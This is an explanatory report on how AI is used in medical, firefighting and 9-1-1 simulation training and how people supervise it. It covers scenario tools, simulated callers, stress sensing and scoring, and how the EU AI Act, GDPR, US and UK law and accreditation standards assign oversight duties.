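# Human oversight of AI in medical and emergency-response training, and how it is assured

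## How AI is used in simulation training and where experts decide

Simulation training is practice on a staged case, with manikins, actors, screens or headsets in place of a real patient or emergency. Hospitals, ambulance services, fire departments and emergency call centres use it so that trainees can experience rare and dangerous situations before they face them at work. The staged case, called a scenario, consists of a starting situation, the events that may follow and the learning goals. An instructor, often called a facilitator by healthcare educators, runs the session and is responsible for it.

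AI systems now do some of the instructor's work, including writing scenarios, playing patients and callers, adjusting a case's difficulty while it runs, and reporting on the trainee's performance. Cheng and McGregor (2025), in *Applications of artificial intelligence in healthcare simulation*, call the uptake "largely opportunistic", with isolated demonstrations of feasibility in different parts of the field. Instructors and AI systems have no settled division of labour, so whoever is responsible for a training programme has to work out which decisions a person still makes for each tool.

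### How a session runs

The session starts with a briefing, in which the instructor goes over the learning goals, roles, equipment and how trainees will be evaluated. The instructor also asks them to accept a "fiction contract", an agreement to act as if the case were real. Persico, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) say in *Healthcare Simulation Standard of Best Practice® Prebriefing* that this stage should also establish psychological safety, so that trainees will speak up and take risks without fearing the consequences. The whole session can take less than an hour. In *Disseminated Intravascular Coagulation in a High-Risk Pediatric Oncology Patient*, a published teaching case, the briefing takes 10 minutes, the scenario 15 and the discussion afterwards 25.

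Human instructors have always adapted scenarios live. They watch and steer, mostly with cues such as a laboratory result, a phone call from another department, an alarm or a remark from a relative. *Healthcare Simulation Standards of Best Practice Facilitation* (DiGregorio, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the cues that designers write into the case from unplanned ones, called "lifesavers", that instructors improvise when trainees do something unexpected.

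Several people may share the work of running a simulation. *Sympathomimetic-Induced Hyperthermia and Hyponatremia*, an emergency medicine case, needs a facilitator, who watches the team and tells a technician how the patient's condition should change; a simulated patient, who waits for an agreed signal to start a seizure; and an actor playing a nurse, who gives hints if the team gets stuck. Large emergency exercises divide the roles further. Under the US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *Exercise Plan* (2020), controllers set the pace, simulators phone in as journalists or next of kin, evaluators compare performance with set targets, and a safety controller protects everyone present from real harm. Call-taker training is smaller but still labour-intensive. According to *Sim911* (2024), each practice call takes three people (call-taker, caller and instructor), and a trainee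 typically completes 60 calls.

The next step is debriefing, a guided discussion in which trainees examine what they did and why. It usually moves from first reactions to analysis, and then to what trainees can apply in real work. Decker, Sapp and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Simulation Standards of Best Practice®*, report that debriefings in the research lasted 15 to 45 minutes, and that 20 to 30 minutes seemed best.

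Assessment can use the same room and case as teaching, but the rules for recordings and feedback differ. Formative assessment is meant to help a trainee improve, while summative assessment decides whether the trainee passes or gets a certificate. A briefing template from Texas Tech's health sciences centre, TTUHSC (2025), includes a promise to trainees in a teaching session that nobody will use the recordings to evaluate them. In an assessment the recordings do serve that purpose, and feedback may come later. The type of session also determines whether an automated AI report serves as advice to trainees or as evidence for judging them.

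### What AI does in the training

In *Can a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Be Used to Create Mass Casualty*, Navarro, Atkinson and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT-4 to draft mass-casualty scenarios, a job that normally takes a multidisciplinary trauma team. They graded the drafts with a validated scoring tool.

AI is most often used to play the patient, at least in medical schools. More than half of the studies reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in undergraduate medical education clinical skills curricula* concern AI-played patients or generated clinical simulations, mostly for low-stakes practice in history-taking and communication. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes a system in Nashville that plays emergency callers over ordinary call-centre telephones. Staff choose among 57 incident types and 100 caller personas, which vary in age, emotional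 state, command of the language and vulnerability. The system also checks each protocol step and writes a report explaining which steps the trainee completed or missed.

Other tools change the difficulty. *Too Hard, Too Easy, Just Right* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ProACT, a virtual-reality trainer for firefighters in which the fire responds to the trainee. The designers choose a window of acceptable finishing times, from τ_min to τ_max. While the trainee works, the software compares their progress with the pace needed to finish within the window. It then adjusts how readily flames spread between neighbouring cells of a three-dimensional grid, on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model separately updates how flammable each object is. The formal aim is to maximise P(τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max), the probability that the finishing time τ falls in the window, and this formula does not include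 the trainee's technique.

Signals from a trainee's body can also guide the difficulty of an exercise. *Adaptive Realities*, by Pretolesi, Regal and colleagues, describes a training platform for medical first responders, who assess and treat casualties at a disaster scene. Wearable sensors record heart activity and skin conductance, and a classifier uses each five-second stretch of data to estimate how stressed the trainee is. If the estimate falls below a threshold (70% in one example), the software suggests adding a stressor, such as a siren, an uncooperative bystander or a worsening patient. The researchers found that the body signals were noisy and sometimes missing.

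After a simulation session, AI can summarise performance and conduct the debriefing conversation. Stocks, Place and colleagues (2026) identify four kinds of these tools in *AI integration in healthcare simulation debriefing* and consider their use still exploratory. Scoring is more sensitive, and the MGH Institute of Health Professions, a school affiliated with the Mass General Brigham hospitals, describes AI that points educators to performance gaps but does not grade students independently.

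The clearest numerical case for using AI is in planning the next session, because trainers cannot review every call. Chen, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *PACE*, put the review and feedback for one simulated 9-1-1 call at 11.58 minutes. A trainer has about 12 trainees, each of whom makes at least 36 calls (three sessions of 12), so reviewing them all would take over 83 hours per day of training. The PACE software keeps a running estimate of each trainee's mastery of 1,053 points on a map of call-taking skills and conditions. Evidence of success adds to a count α, evidence of failure adds to a count β, and the estimate is α/(α+β). A success that the caller prompted counts half, and a misconception counts one and a half times. The software then applies part of each result to similar skills and recommends a batch of five practice scenarios.

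Experienced training officers agreed with 95.45% of PACE's recommendations. The evidence that it brings trainees to competence 19.5% faster is weaker, because Chen and colleagues measured this on language-model agents playing trainees. PACE also uses results on one skill to update its mastery estimates for similar skills, so a trainer may see a mastery figure for a skill nobody has watched the trainee perform.

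### Levels of support, and who starts a change

Van Oijen, in *Augmented Intelligence for Instructional Systems in Simulation-based Training*, sorts machine support for instructors into five levels. The examples come from military training, but the levels carry over easily:

- Activity perception: the machine turns raw simulator data into an account of what the trainee is doing.
- Performance measurement: it computes figures, such as the time before a trainee reaches the first casualty.
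- Performance assessment: it compares those figures with a standard.
- Instructional planning: it recommends what to practise next, or how to change the present exercise.
- Adaptation: it makes the change.

Arrangements range from the instructor doing all five tasks to the machine doing all of them without the instructor's involvement. Each task depends on the ones before it, so an instructor who approves a recommendation is also relying on a measurement and an assessment, often without having seen either.

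The levels do not specify who or what has trigger authority, meaning which person, rule or model starts an event. In a fixed script, the designers decide this in advance, so the siren sounds in minute six whatever the trainees do. A rule-driven scenario branches depending on the trainees' actions. In *Management of an Obstructed Tracheostomy in a Limited-Resource Setting*, the patient improves once the team has taken the expected actions and otherwise deteriorates in a set way, so an expert can read every branch beforehand. A recommender proposes a change and waits for approval, as the first-responder platform does with its stressors, while ProACT acts without approval.

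Real products mix these arrangements. Pretolesi and colleagues recommend that high-impact changes wait for the trainer's consent while small ones go ahead, provided the trainer can reverse them. In the Nashville system, staff choose the incident and the caller's persona, but the model generates the caller's words during the call, so nobody approves them beforehand.

### An example: the overturned bus

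In an invented example, a bus has overturned outside a railway station. Twelve casualties, played by eight manikins and four actors, lie around a training hall. Four paramedic trainees, A, B, C and D, have twenty minutes for triage, sorting the casualties by how urgently each needs treatment. One instructor is in charge. The trainees wear heart and skin sensors. An AI system reads the sensors, follows the triage decisions and proposes stressors on the instructor's tablet, each with a one-line reason. The instructor accepts, modifies or rejects each proposal. The AI may adjust the background noise by itself within safety limits, which are set in advance and restrict what it may change and how far. Any other change needs the instructor's approval on the tablet.

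In minute nine the AI proposes that casualty 7, the manikin B is examining, should stop breathing. The reason shown on the screen is B's low stress estimate. The instructor has been watching C argue with an actor. She looks across and sees that B has not moved for a while. B may be calm or frozen, or a sensor may have slipped, and she has perhaps ten seconds to decide whether to accept the proposal.

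### Three points of control

Pretolesi and colleagues place human control at three points, which they call authoring, run-time and review.

Before the session, an expert reads the scenario, sets the safety limits and gives sign-off, a recorded decision by a named person that an AI output may be used. This is the only stage when anyone has time to think. In the bus exercise, someone should have decided at this stage whether to include "stops breathing" among the AI's options at all, and how many stressors one trainee may get in twenty minutes.

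During the session, trainers control the AI by approving its proposals and, when necessary, overriding it, which means stopping, reversing or replacing what it has done or proposed. Pretolesi and colleagues first explored full automation but gave it up after trainers in their workshops insisted on consenting to each stressor beforehand and having a fast veto when circumstances changed. The trainers had good reason, since a person in the room can see that B is not moving. But trainers have the least attention to spare during the session, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should lead one to reject it, can make them approve proposals without thinking.

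After the session, experts review the logs, the recordings and the AI's reports. They cannot undo what a trainee went through, but they can correct a false lesson in the debriefing, discard an unreliable score before it counts, and tighten the limits for the next group. In Nashville, quality-assurance staff compare the AI's assessments with the audio recordings and protocol documents before the results go to the training staff. Whatever the law requires of supervisors, a programme that lets AI act alone during the session relies heavily on expert decisions made before and after it.

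### Three routes to harm

A safeguard against one kind of harm may do nothing about another, so it is worth keeping them apart.

A trainee can be harmed during the session itself. The US template for emergency exercises puts participants' safety ahead of exercise events, and the safety controller and exercise director decide when a real emergency warrants a pause. AI could also raise the pressure on someone who is already overwhelmed, as would happen if B had frozen and the instructor tapped "accept". Equipment can cause ill effects too. When Pretolesi and colleagues compared four types of display for operators of a search-and-rescue robot, immersive virtual reality produced the most ill effects, in a category that includes motion sickness.

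A session can also go smoothly while the trainee learns something wrong, and a patient can be harmed months later as a result. Pretolesi and colleagues warn that "misadapted scenarios can normalise unsafe behaviours". ProACT's formula allows this, because a firefighter with poor technique who falls behind gets a slower fire, may finish inside the window and then counts as on target. AI-played patients can mislead trainees more subtly. Participants in studies that *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists* reviewed found simulated clients too agreeable and short on nonverbal information, which prepares trainees poorly for clients who are disagreeable and say little. A stop button doesn't help in these cases, because nothing in the room looks like an emergency.

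Small gaps in skill can also have wide effects. Chen and colleagues generated 500 artificial calls from a call centre's manual and calculated how many would fail evaluation if the trainee lacked a single skill. On average, 48.8% failed. For instance, checking whether a patient is conscious determines what the call-taker does next in cardiac arrest, choking, drowning and overdose. The calculation used the structure of the manual and involved no trainees, but it shows how a single bad lesson could affect many kinds of patient.

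Training without AI also has gaps, and a fair comparison has to include them. *Sim911* found over 200 kinds of incident in real calls, 40 of which trainees encountered in initial training. Only 4 of the 33 training scenarios it examined featured vulnerable callers. An AI caller with a hundred personas might well prevent more harm from gaps like these than it causes.

The remaining risk is a wrong verdict on the trainee, which passes someone unfit or fails someone fit. Chen and colleagues warn that someone labelled "competent in medical calls" may manage routine chest pain and still struggle with an overdose or a sick child. Failing a fit trainee deprives a capable person of a career and a short-staffed service of a colleague, and Cheng and McGregor caution that bias in AI systems may make outcomes differ by gender, race or ethnicity. Adapting the simulation to each trainee also makes scores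 harder to compare, even when every change is sensible. DiGregorio and colleagues ask instructors to deliver cues consistently when different groups take the same simulation, whereas an AI that tailors stressors to each trainee deliberately varies them. If one trainee's casualty stops breathing and another's does not, the two have taken different tests, and a pass mark that treats their scores alike may fail the better paramedic.

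## What the law requires of those who supervise training AI

European law regulates wrong verdicts on trainees more closely than the other harms just described. The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) imposes few duties for most practice tools but heavy ones for software that helps decide who passes. It splits these duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it professionally. A simulation centre that buys a scoring tool is a deployer. An instructor employed there has no duties of her own under the Act, but the centre must choose its supervisors carefully and give them what they need.

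### When training AI is high-risk

The Act's heavy duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, and two of its points matter most here. Point 3, on education and vocational training, covers software intended to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess the level of education a person should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Point 4, on employment, covers recruitment and the management of staff. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation text whose final version may differ, point 3 extends to adult and non-formal education. A fire academy would qualify, and a hospital's resuscitation course probably would too.

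Whether point 3 covers a system depends mostly on whether the assessment is formative or summative. The Commission interprets "evaluate learning outcomes" as covering only systems that contribute to a final decision on someone's education or career, including through intermediate grades that count towards it. This excludes software that adjusts difficulty to a student's performance, tutoring systems, and dashboards that track progress.

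It is easy to cross this line by accident. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a web page of worked examples, includes a learning assistant that reports on each student's strengths and weaknesses after every unit. The reports help students improve, but teachers also consult them when setting grades, which makes the assistant high-risk. An AI debriefing tool would also be high-risk if examiners read its reports before deciding whether a trainee passes.

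Tools that plan the next session are harder to classify. PACE, the 9-1-1 software that recommends five practice calls at a time, looks like ordinary adaptive learning, but the European Commission also treats as high-risk a system that determines "the most suitable level of course, programme, or training module" for a student to take next. The sensible reading is that choosing practice within a course is formative, while deciding that a trainee may skip a course or move up to the next one is placement. The draft doesn't state this distinction explicitly, and a vendor whose product does both should assume it is high-risk.

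A system's risk class depends on its intended purpose, and the Commission states that human involvement "has no effect" on the classification. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a vendor's promise that "the instructor always decides" describes compliance with one duty and does not take the system out of the high-risk category.

The employment heading may cover tools that the education heading does not. Point 4(b) includes systems intended "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, and it makes no exception for formative use. Many trainees in this field are already employed. A paramedic doing her annual refresher is a worker, and a report on her triage decisions evaluates her performance. However, the Act's recitals justify the employment heading by the effect on careers, livelihoods and workers' rights, and a report that only the trainee and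 her instructor see has little such effect. This is a reasonable argument for excluding purely formative tools, but it is based more on the rule's purpose than on its wording. An employer who relies on it should be able to show that managers cannot access the reports.

Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence a decision. The exemption can apply to a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past human decisions, or prepares for an assessment without making one. A program that averages examiners' marks can qualify. So can one that flags a sudden change in an examiner's grading, provided a person then investigates. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system.

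The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their performance at work, reliability or health. Most software that judges trainees does this. Vendors cannot keep the exemption by splitting a product into modules, since the European Commission would assess linked components as one system if their joint output influences the decision.

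A training centre can also take on the duties of a provider. Under Article 25, this happens when a deployer changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The duties include technical documentation and conformity assessment. A college that bought a practice chatbot and began using its scores for certification would have to meet them, and few colleges could do the paperwork.

### What follows for supervisors and logs

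Article 14 governs the design of a high-risk system. The provider must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
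- stop the system safely.

The Act does not specify how many errors a supervisor should catch or how much time she needs to catch them. In the bus exercise, the instructor had a reject button, a one-line reason and about ten seconds. If that system were high-risk, its maker could meet most of the listed requirements and still have trouble showing that she could oversee it effectively.

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Authority is the requirement a centre can most easily get wrong. An examiner who needs a manager's permission to discard an AI score lacks it, however well she understands the software. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights. Employers must tell affected workers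 and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. If such a system helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them, and under Article 86 anyone the decision significantly affects can ask what part the AI played. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using the system.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so six months will probably be too short if a certificate lasts two years and candidates can appeal.

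Article 4 sets a lighter duty that covers every AI system, high-risk or not. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Since July 2026 it has required only that they take measures to support the development of that literacy, and it expressly does not require them to guarantee any individual a particular level. A centre could therefore comply by running a modest course and still have instructors who are not fit to supervise a high-risk scoring system under Article 26.

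### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the start date of the emotion ban. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the general date for the transparency duties is also unchanged.

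| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, or that a system is reading their emotions (Article 50) | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including education, employment and emotion recognition | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, including medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
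| Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A private training company could therefore spend years using a scorer that was launched in November 2027 and does not meet those requirements. Public ambulance services, fire departments and hospitals have until August 2030 to comply. It is less clear how the rule applies to products built on language models, because their makers often swap the underlying model, and a swap that alters how the product scores people looks like a significant change.

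Even a diligent provider would struggle to prove compliance today. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and describes the others as still in development.

### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, the strictest rule affecting simulation, is already in force. It prohibits selling or using AI to infer emotions in workplaces or education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines broadly enough to include physiological signals. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, although each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined.

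In the bus exercise, a model estimates trainee B's stress from wearable sensors. If B is an employed paramedic, B is plainly at work, while a student in the same hall would be in education. The remaining questions are whether stress is an emotion and whether an exception applies.

There is a good case that the ban covers B's sensors. The European Commission wants "emotions" read broadly and warns providers against relabelling them as attitudes. One of its examples of emotion recognition is a smart watch that uses voice or heart rate to monitor a wearer's mood. In its separate 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission states that general monitoring of stress levels at work does not qualify for the medical or safety exception, which it would not need to state if stress were not an emotion. The Commission also distrusts the technology because its reliability is limited and emotional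 expression varies even within one person. These concerns fit here too, since the first-responder platform's developers found their own signals noisy.

The defence relies first on the recitals, which exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. A racing heart is a physical state, and a paramedic's heart may race because she has just carried someone up a flight of stairs. This argument works for a device that shows heart rate or warns of heat strain in a firefighter, but it is weak for a model whose output is labelled "stress" and which the instructor is meant to use to judge whether the trainee feels under pressure.

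The safety exception is a weak basis for the system in B's case. Under the 2025 guidelines, the exception is narrow and safety means only the protection of life and health. The trainee's own welfare counts, and paramedics who have practised under pressure may well treat patients better. But the system responded to a low stress estimate by proposing to make the exercise harder, which is a teaching purpose. A version that could only pause the exercise or advise against a further stressor would have a much stronger claim to the exception.

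Two examples in the same 2025 guidelines help the defence most. The Commission accepts emotion recognition for learning purposes in role-play, such as training actors or teachers, if the results cannot affect the trainee's evaluation or certification. It also accepts it for the personal training of call-centre staff, if the results are not shared with human resources and do not affect the employment relationship. A staged bus crash with actors is close to role-play. But Article 5 itself contains no exception for training, and the guidelines do not bind courts, so the Court of Justice could read the article more strictly.

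On balance, estimating a paramedic's stress during an exercise falls within the wording of the ban, and those who do it rely on the Commission's tolerance of role-play. That tolerance no longer applies once the estimate is passed to an examiner, added to a personnel file or counted towards a pass mark. A centre that wants to avoid the legal risk can do without the sensors and adapt the exercise to what trainees do, such as how long they take to reach a casualty. If it keeps the sensors, Article 50 already requires it to tell trainees about the emotion recognition. From December 2027 the system will also be high-risk under a separate heading of Annex III, point 1(c), which covers emotion recognition wherever the Act permits it.

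### Four systems classified

Answering four questions in order settles most cases: whether the system infers emotions from the body or voice, whether its purpose appears in Annex III, whether it can use an exemption if so, and what other duties remain.

A **scenario-writing tool** that drafts practice cases for an instructor to edit falls outside Annex III because it does not evaluate trainees or infer anything about them. The European Commission places software that checks a teacher's exam for errors under the education heading, but exempts it because it does not change the exam's content or difficulty. That reasoning does not cover a tool that writes exam cases. A closer parallel is a tool that suggests questions an educator can use to assess a student's readiness, which the Commission exempts as preparatory. A tool that drafts exam cases is therefore probably not high-risk as long as the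 examiner chooses the case and judges the trainee, but its provider must document the exemption.

The **live stressor recommender** comes in two versions. The first proposes a harder or easier case based on the trainees' actions. This is adaptive learning and falls outside the education heading, though an employer must still consider point 4(b). The second uses an estimate of stress. If the ban on emotion recognition does not prohibit this version, it is high-risk under point 1(c). The Article 6(3) exemption does not apply, even though the instructor must tap "accept", because estimating a person's stress from personal data is profiling. If either version runs during a certification exam, it changes the test on which the verdict depends, which is a strong reason to treat it as part of the assessment system.

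An automatic scorer used for certification is high-risk under the AI Act, even if two examiners countersign every result. It is intended to evaluate learning outcomes, its output contributes to a qualification, and scoring a named person is profiling, so no exemption is available. Where the candidates are employees and the result affects promotion or continued employment, the employment heading applies as well. The Act's oversight duties will start in December 2027, but data-protection law already applies.

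The last example is the **practice chatbot**, which plays a patient or an emergency caller. If it gives only formative feedback and leads to no certificate, it is not high-risk under the education heading. Its provider must design it so that trainees know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, which it may not be over an ordinary telephone. The briefing can tell them this without spoiling the exercise. Two added features would change the chatbot's legal treatment. If the transcript counts towards a grade, the chatbot becomes an assessment tool. If it analyses a trainee's voice to report how anxious or empathetic she sounded, it infers emotions from biometric data, and the ban may apply. Judging typed words for empathy does not raise that problem, because the content of a text is not biometric data.

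### Decisions made by software alone

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing someone a paramedic certificate surely has such an effect, while recommending another practice call does not. Decisions covered by Article 22 are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents, and consent from an employee or student is rarely free enough to rely on. In the contract and consent cases, the candidate can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

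To judge whether a decision is "solely" automated, European data-protection authorities look for a human reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result and who considers all the relevant data. An examiner who signs forty AI verdicts in a morning is a poor safeguard and may be no legal defence. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score was itself a decision where a lender drew strongly on it. By analogy, a vendor's competence score could be the decision even though the college issues the certificate.

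Article 22 of the GDPR therefore already applies to AI that scores trainees without human supervision, about a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to the same product. Heart readings from sensors that reveal something about a person's health are also special-category data under the GDPR, so a centre needs a specific legal ground to process them.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

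No US federal statute requires a training centre to put a human in charge of its AI, keep event logs or refrain from estimating stress, but general laws still apply to the results. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids discrimination in apprenticeships and on-the-job training, and using a biased AI scorer does not excuse it. The Americans with Disabilities Act limits medical examinations of employees to those that are job-related and consistent with business necessity, so requiring staff to wear heart sensors could become an issue. The Act also requires reasonable accommodation, which could matter for a trainee who takes beta blockers. These drugs slow the heart, so a stress model may classify her as calm while she is struggling. Students at federally funded colleges can inspect their education records and ask for corrections.

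Some states go further. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as selection for training or apprenticeship, and has required them to tell employees when they use AI for such decisions. California's employment regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, compared with the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs. From January 2027, California's privacy rules will also place duties on larger for-profit businesses that let software decide on admissions or educational credentials. A business avoids these duties if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This is close to the European test for meaningful review. Colorado passed a broader law on high-risk AI in 2024 but then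 postponed it, so a programme there should check the current text and effective date.

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and no equivalent of the emotion ban, though its Information Commissioner's Office warned organisations in 2022 about immature emotion-analysis technology. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British version of Article 22. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone in more circumstances, provided they inform the person affected and allow them to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for special-category data such as health information. Under the Equality Act 2010, employers, education providers and bodies that award professional qualifications must avoid discrimination and make reasonable adjustments. British and American vendors must comply with the AI Act when they sell to training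 centres in the EU.

### When training software is a medical device

Whether a patient simulator is legally a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends, not on its appearance or whether its AI discusses diagnoses. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for medical purposes in human beings, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. Simulating disease in a manikin for training is not one of these purposes. US law uses a similar test, and the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on software lists educational tools for health professionals among the products that are not devices, including games that simulate cardiac arrest to teach resuscitation. British law also uses intended medical purpose as the test.

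The answer changes when the software makes a medical claim about a real person. It probably changes for a surgical simulator that loads an actual patient's scan so that the team can plan an operation. It probably also changes for a wearable sold to detect heart-rhythm disorders in trainees, but not for one that only displays their pulse during an exercise.

This boundary also limits how a vendor can describe a stress estimate. The Commission's 2025 guidelines tie therapeutic use under the emotion ban's medical exception to certified medical devices, so a vendor that calls its estimate medical to escape the ban exposes itself to device regulation. If the product needs assessment by an outside body, the AI Act also makes it high-risk, with duties from August 2028. Calling the estimate a training aid avoids the device rules, but the vendor then has to rely on the role-play examples to escape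 the ban.

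## What training and professional standards require

The AI Act does not regulate most practice tools, and the United States has no equivalent law, so most of an instructor's everyday rules come from professional bodies and accreditors. Many of these rules are older than the AI tools. They require programmes to put a named person in charge, have someone approve the plan and keep certain records. A programme that ignores them can lose its accreditation or, in some places, break the law. Nearly all the documents that deal directly with AI are advisory.

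### Who must be in charge

The International Nursing Association for Clinical Simulation and Learning (INACSL) publishes ten detailed standards for healthcare simulation, the Healthcare Simulation Standards of Best Practice. They are voluntary, although some US nursing regulators refer to them in their own rules. INACSL endorses simulation programmes that meet the four standards on prebriefing, facilitation, debriefing and professional integrity (INACSL, 2025).

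The facilitation standard by DiGregorio and colleagues makes the facilitator responsible for the entire session. She must have specific training in simulation teaching and know every part of the session beforehand, including the script and the cues. The standard mentions AI only in the publisher's copyright notice, which reserves the rights to AI training. Its requirements still apply when AI plays the patient, but the script requirement becomes hard to meet because the facilitator can't know lines that the model has not yet generated. She can know what the model may reveal, what it must never do and how it tends to behave, and she learns most of that by trying it out.

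The Society for Simulation in Healthcare (SSH) accredits whole programmes. Its *Core Accreditation Standards Companion Document* (2021) requires each programme to have a director, whatever their job title, with authority over daily operations and enough time for the work. A person or committee above the director must review what the programme does. To be accredited for teaching, a programme also needs an overseer with expertise in simulation. SSH's *Teaching/Education Accreditation Standards Companion Document* (2021) gives examples of this expertise, such as two years' experience or a fellowship.

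Neither document sets rules for AI. An accredited centre does have someone with the authority to refuse or withdraw an AI tool, but none of the suggested qualifications for that role concerns software. The society published a new edition in October 2026. All applicants must meet it from 15 February 2027 (*SSH Announces Updated 2026 Full Accreditation Standards*, 2026). Centres applying from then on should check the new edition for rules on AI.

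Medical education standards make people responsible for programmes and assessments more than for individual sessions. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which accredits US residency programmes, requires a program director with authority and accountability for the whole programme. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council (GMC) sets binding standards for medical schools and postgraduate training. Its *Promoting excellence*, in force since 2016, requires assessors to have expertise in what they assess and to be able to justify their decisions. The GMC did not write this requirement with AI scoring in mind, but an examiner who adopts an AI score she cannot explain will struggle to justify the result.

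Fire training has the strictest chain of command. The National Fire Protection Association's NFPA 1403 covers live-fire training, in which trainees fight real flames. The association has been merging this standard with its other training standards. Departments must follow NFPA 1403 where a state or local authority adopts it. An instructor in charge runs the exercise, and a separate safety officer who sees danger may intervene in any part of it, regardless of rank. The safety officer may not take on conflicting duties. Most AI-supported simulations have no separate safety officer. In the bus exercise, one instructor was teaching four trainees while also watching for distress and approving the AI's proposals.

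Large US emergency exercises follow the Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), a federal doctrine that recipients of some preparedness grants must use. An exercise director is in overall charge, and a senior controller supervises the controllers, whose job is separate from the evaluators'. This separation matters for AI because a single product may both change the exercise and score how trainees cope with the change.

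Two US professional associations, APCO and NENA, publish voluntary standards for 9-1-1 call-takers. APCO's minimum training standard makes each agency responsible for its curriculum, instructors and training records, and a separate APCO standard covers the training officers who coach new call-takers at the console. Agencies that want APCO's certificate for their training programme must meet the minimum standard, and some states use it in their own rules. APCO wrote these standards for human instructors and role-players.

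### Who approves the plan

The facilitation standard requires a needs assessment and a pilot test before a simulation goes into full use. This suits a fixed script, which runs much the same way every time. But an AI-played caller may be calm in the pilot and say something clinically wrong in the fourth session. The standard does not specify how many trial runs are enough, which is the main question when piloting a generative tool.

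SSH's teaching standards require programmes to involve competent simulation specialists in scenario design and to follow a standard design process. The suggested evidence includes a checklist showing that designers completed every step. These rules already cover AI-written scenarios because they apply to how the programme designs an activity, regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. A centre that takes a case straight from a chatbot into a simulation has not followed the process. However, the documents do not require one named person to sign each scenario.

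To be accredited, a US paramedic programme needs a medical director, a physician who must review and approve the medical content of the curriculum and the instruments used to evaluate students. An AI-written overdose case is curriculum content, and an AI scorer is an evaluation instrument, so the medical director should approve both. The rule does not specify how the director should examine a scorer whose workings the vendor keeps secret.

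In its assessment standards, the Society for Simulation in Healthcare (2021) accepts scoring tools from peer-reviewed journals and those defined by professional societies, licensing bodies or certification organisations. Programmes may also modify a tool or create a new one if an expert panel review justifies it. A vendor's AI score probably needs such a review unless someone has published a validation of it. The Nashville call-taking system shows what a panel could examine. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* describes how the developers worked with call-centre experts to turn 1,651 protocol requirements into formal rules, such as asking for the address within the first three turns of the conversation. The language model judges only narrow points, such as whether the call-taker asked for an address. An expert can read these rules and object to a particular one, but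 cannot do so with a single score for "call handling".

Live-fire instructors need a written plan before the burn. They brief everyone on it, walk participants through the building and agree on an evacuation signal. HSEEP's counterpart to the plan is the Master Scenario Events List, a timeline of planned events, or "injects", that lists when each happens, who delivers it, who receives it and how the players should respond. Planners can include contingency injects, which controllers use only if the players miss an expected action. This is a useful model for AI adaptation because experts approve the optional events in advance, so only their timing is decided during the exercise.

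### What goes on record

SSH requires written policies on at least seven subjects, including confidentiality, physical and psychological safety, video recording and data retention. The retention policy should cover how the programme acquires data, where it stores them, who has access and when it deletes them. Retention periods may differ between teaching and high-stakes assessment. An AI system's logs are data about learners, so this policy needs to cover them too. SSH's reviewers also look at design documents for selected activities, and they expect to see three improvements made in the past 24 months and how the programme resolved any complaints.

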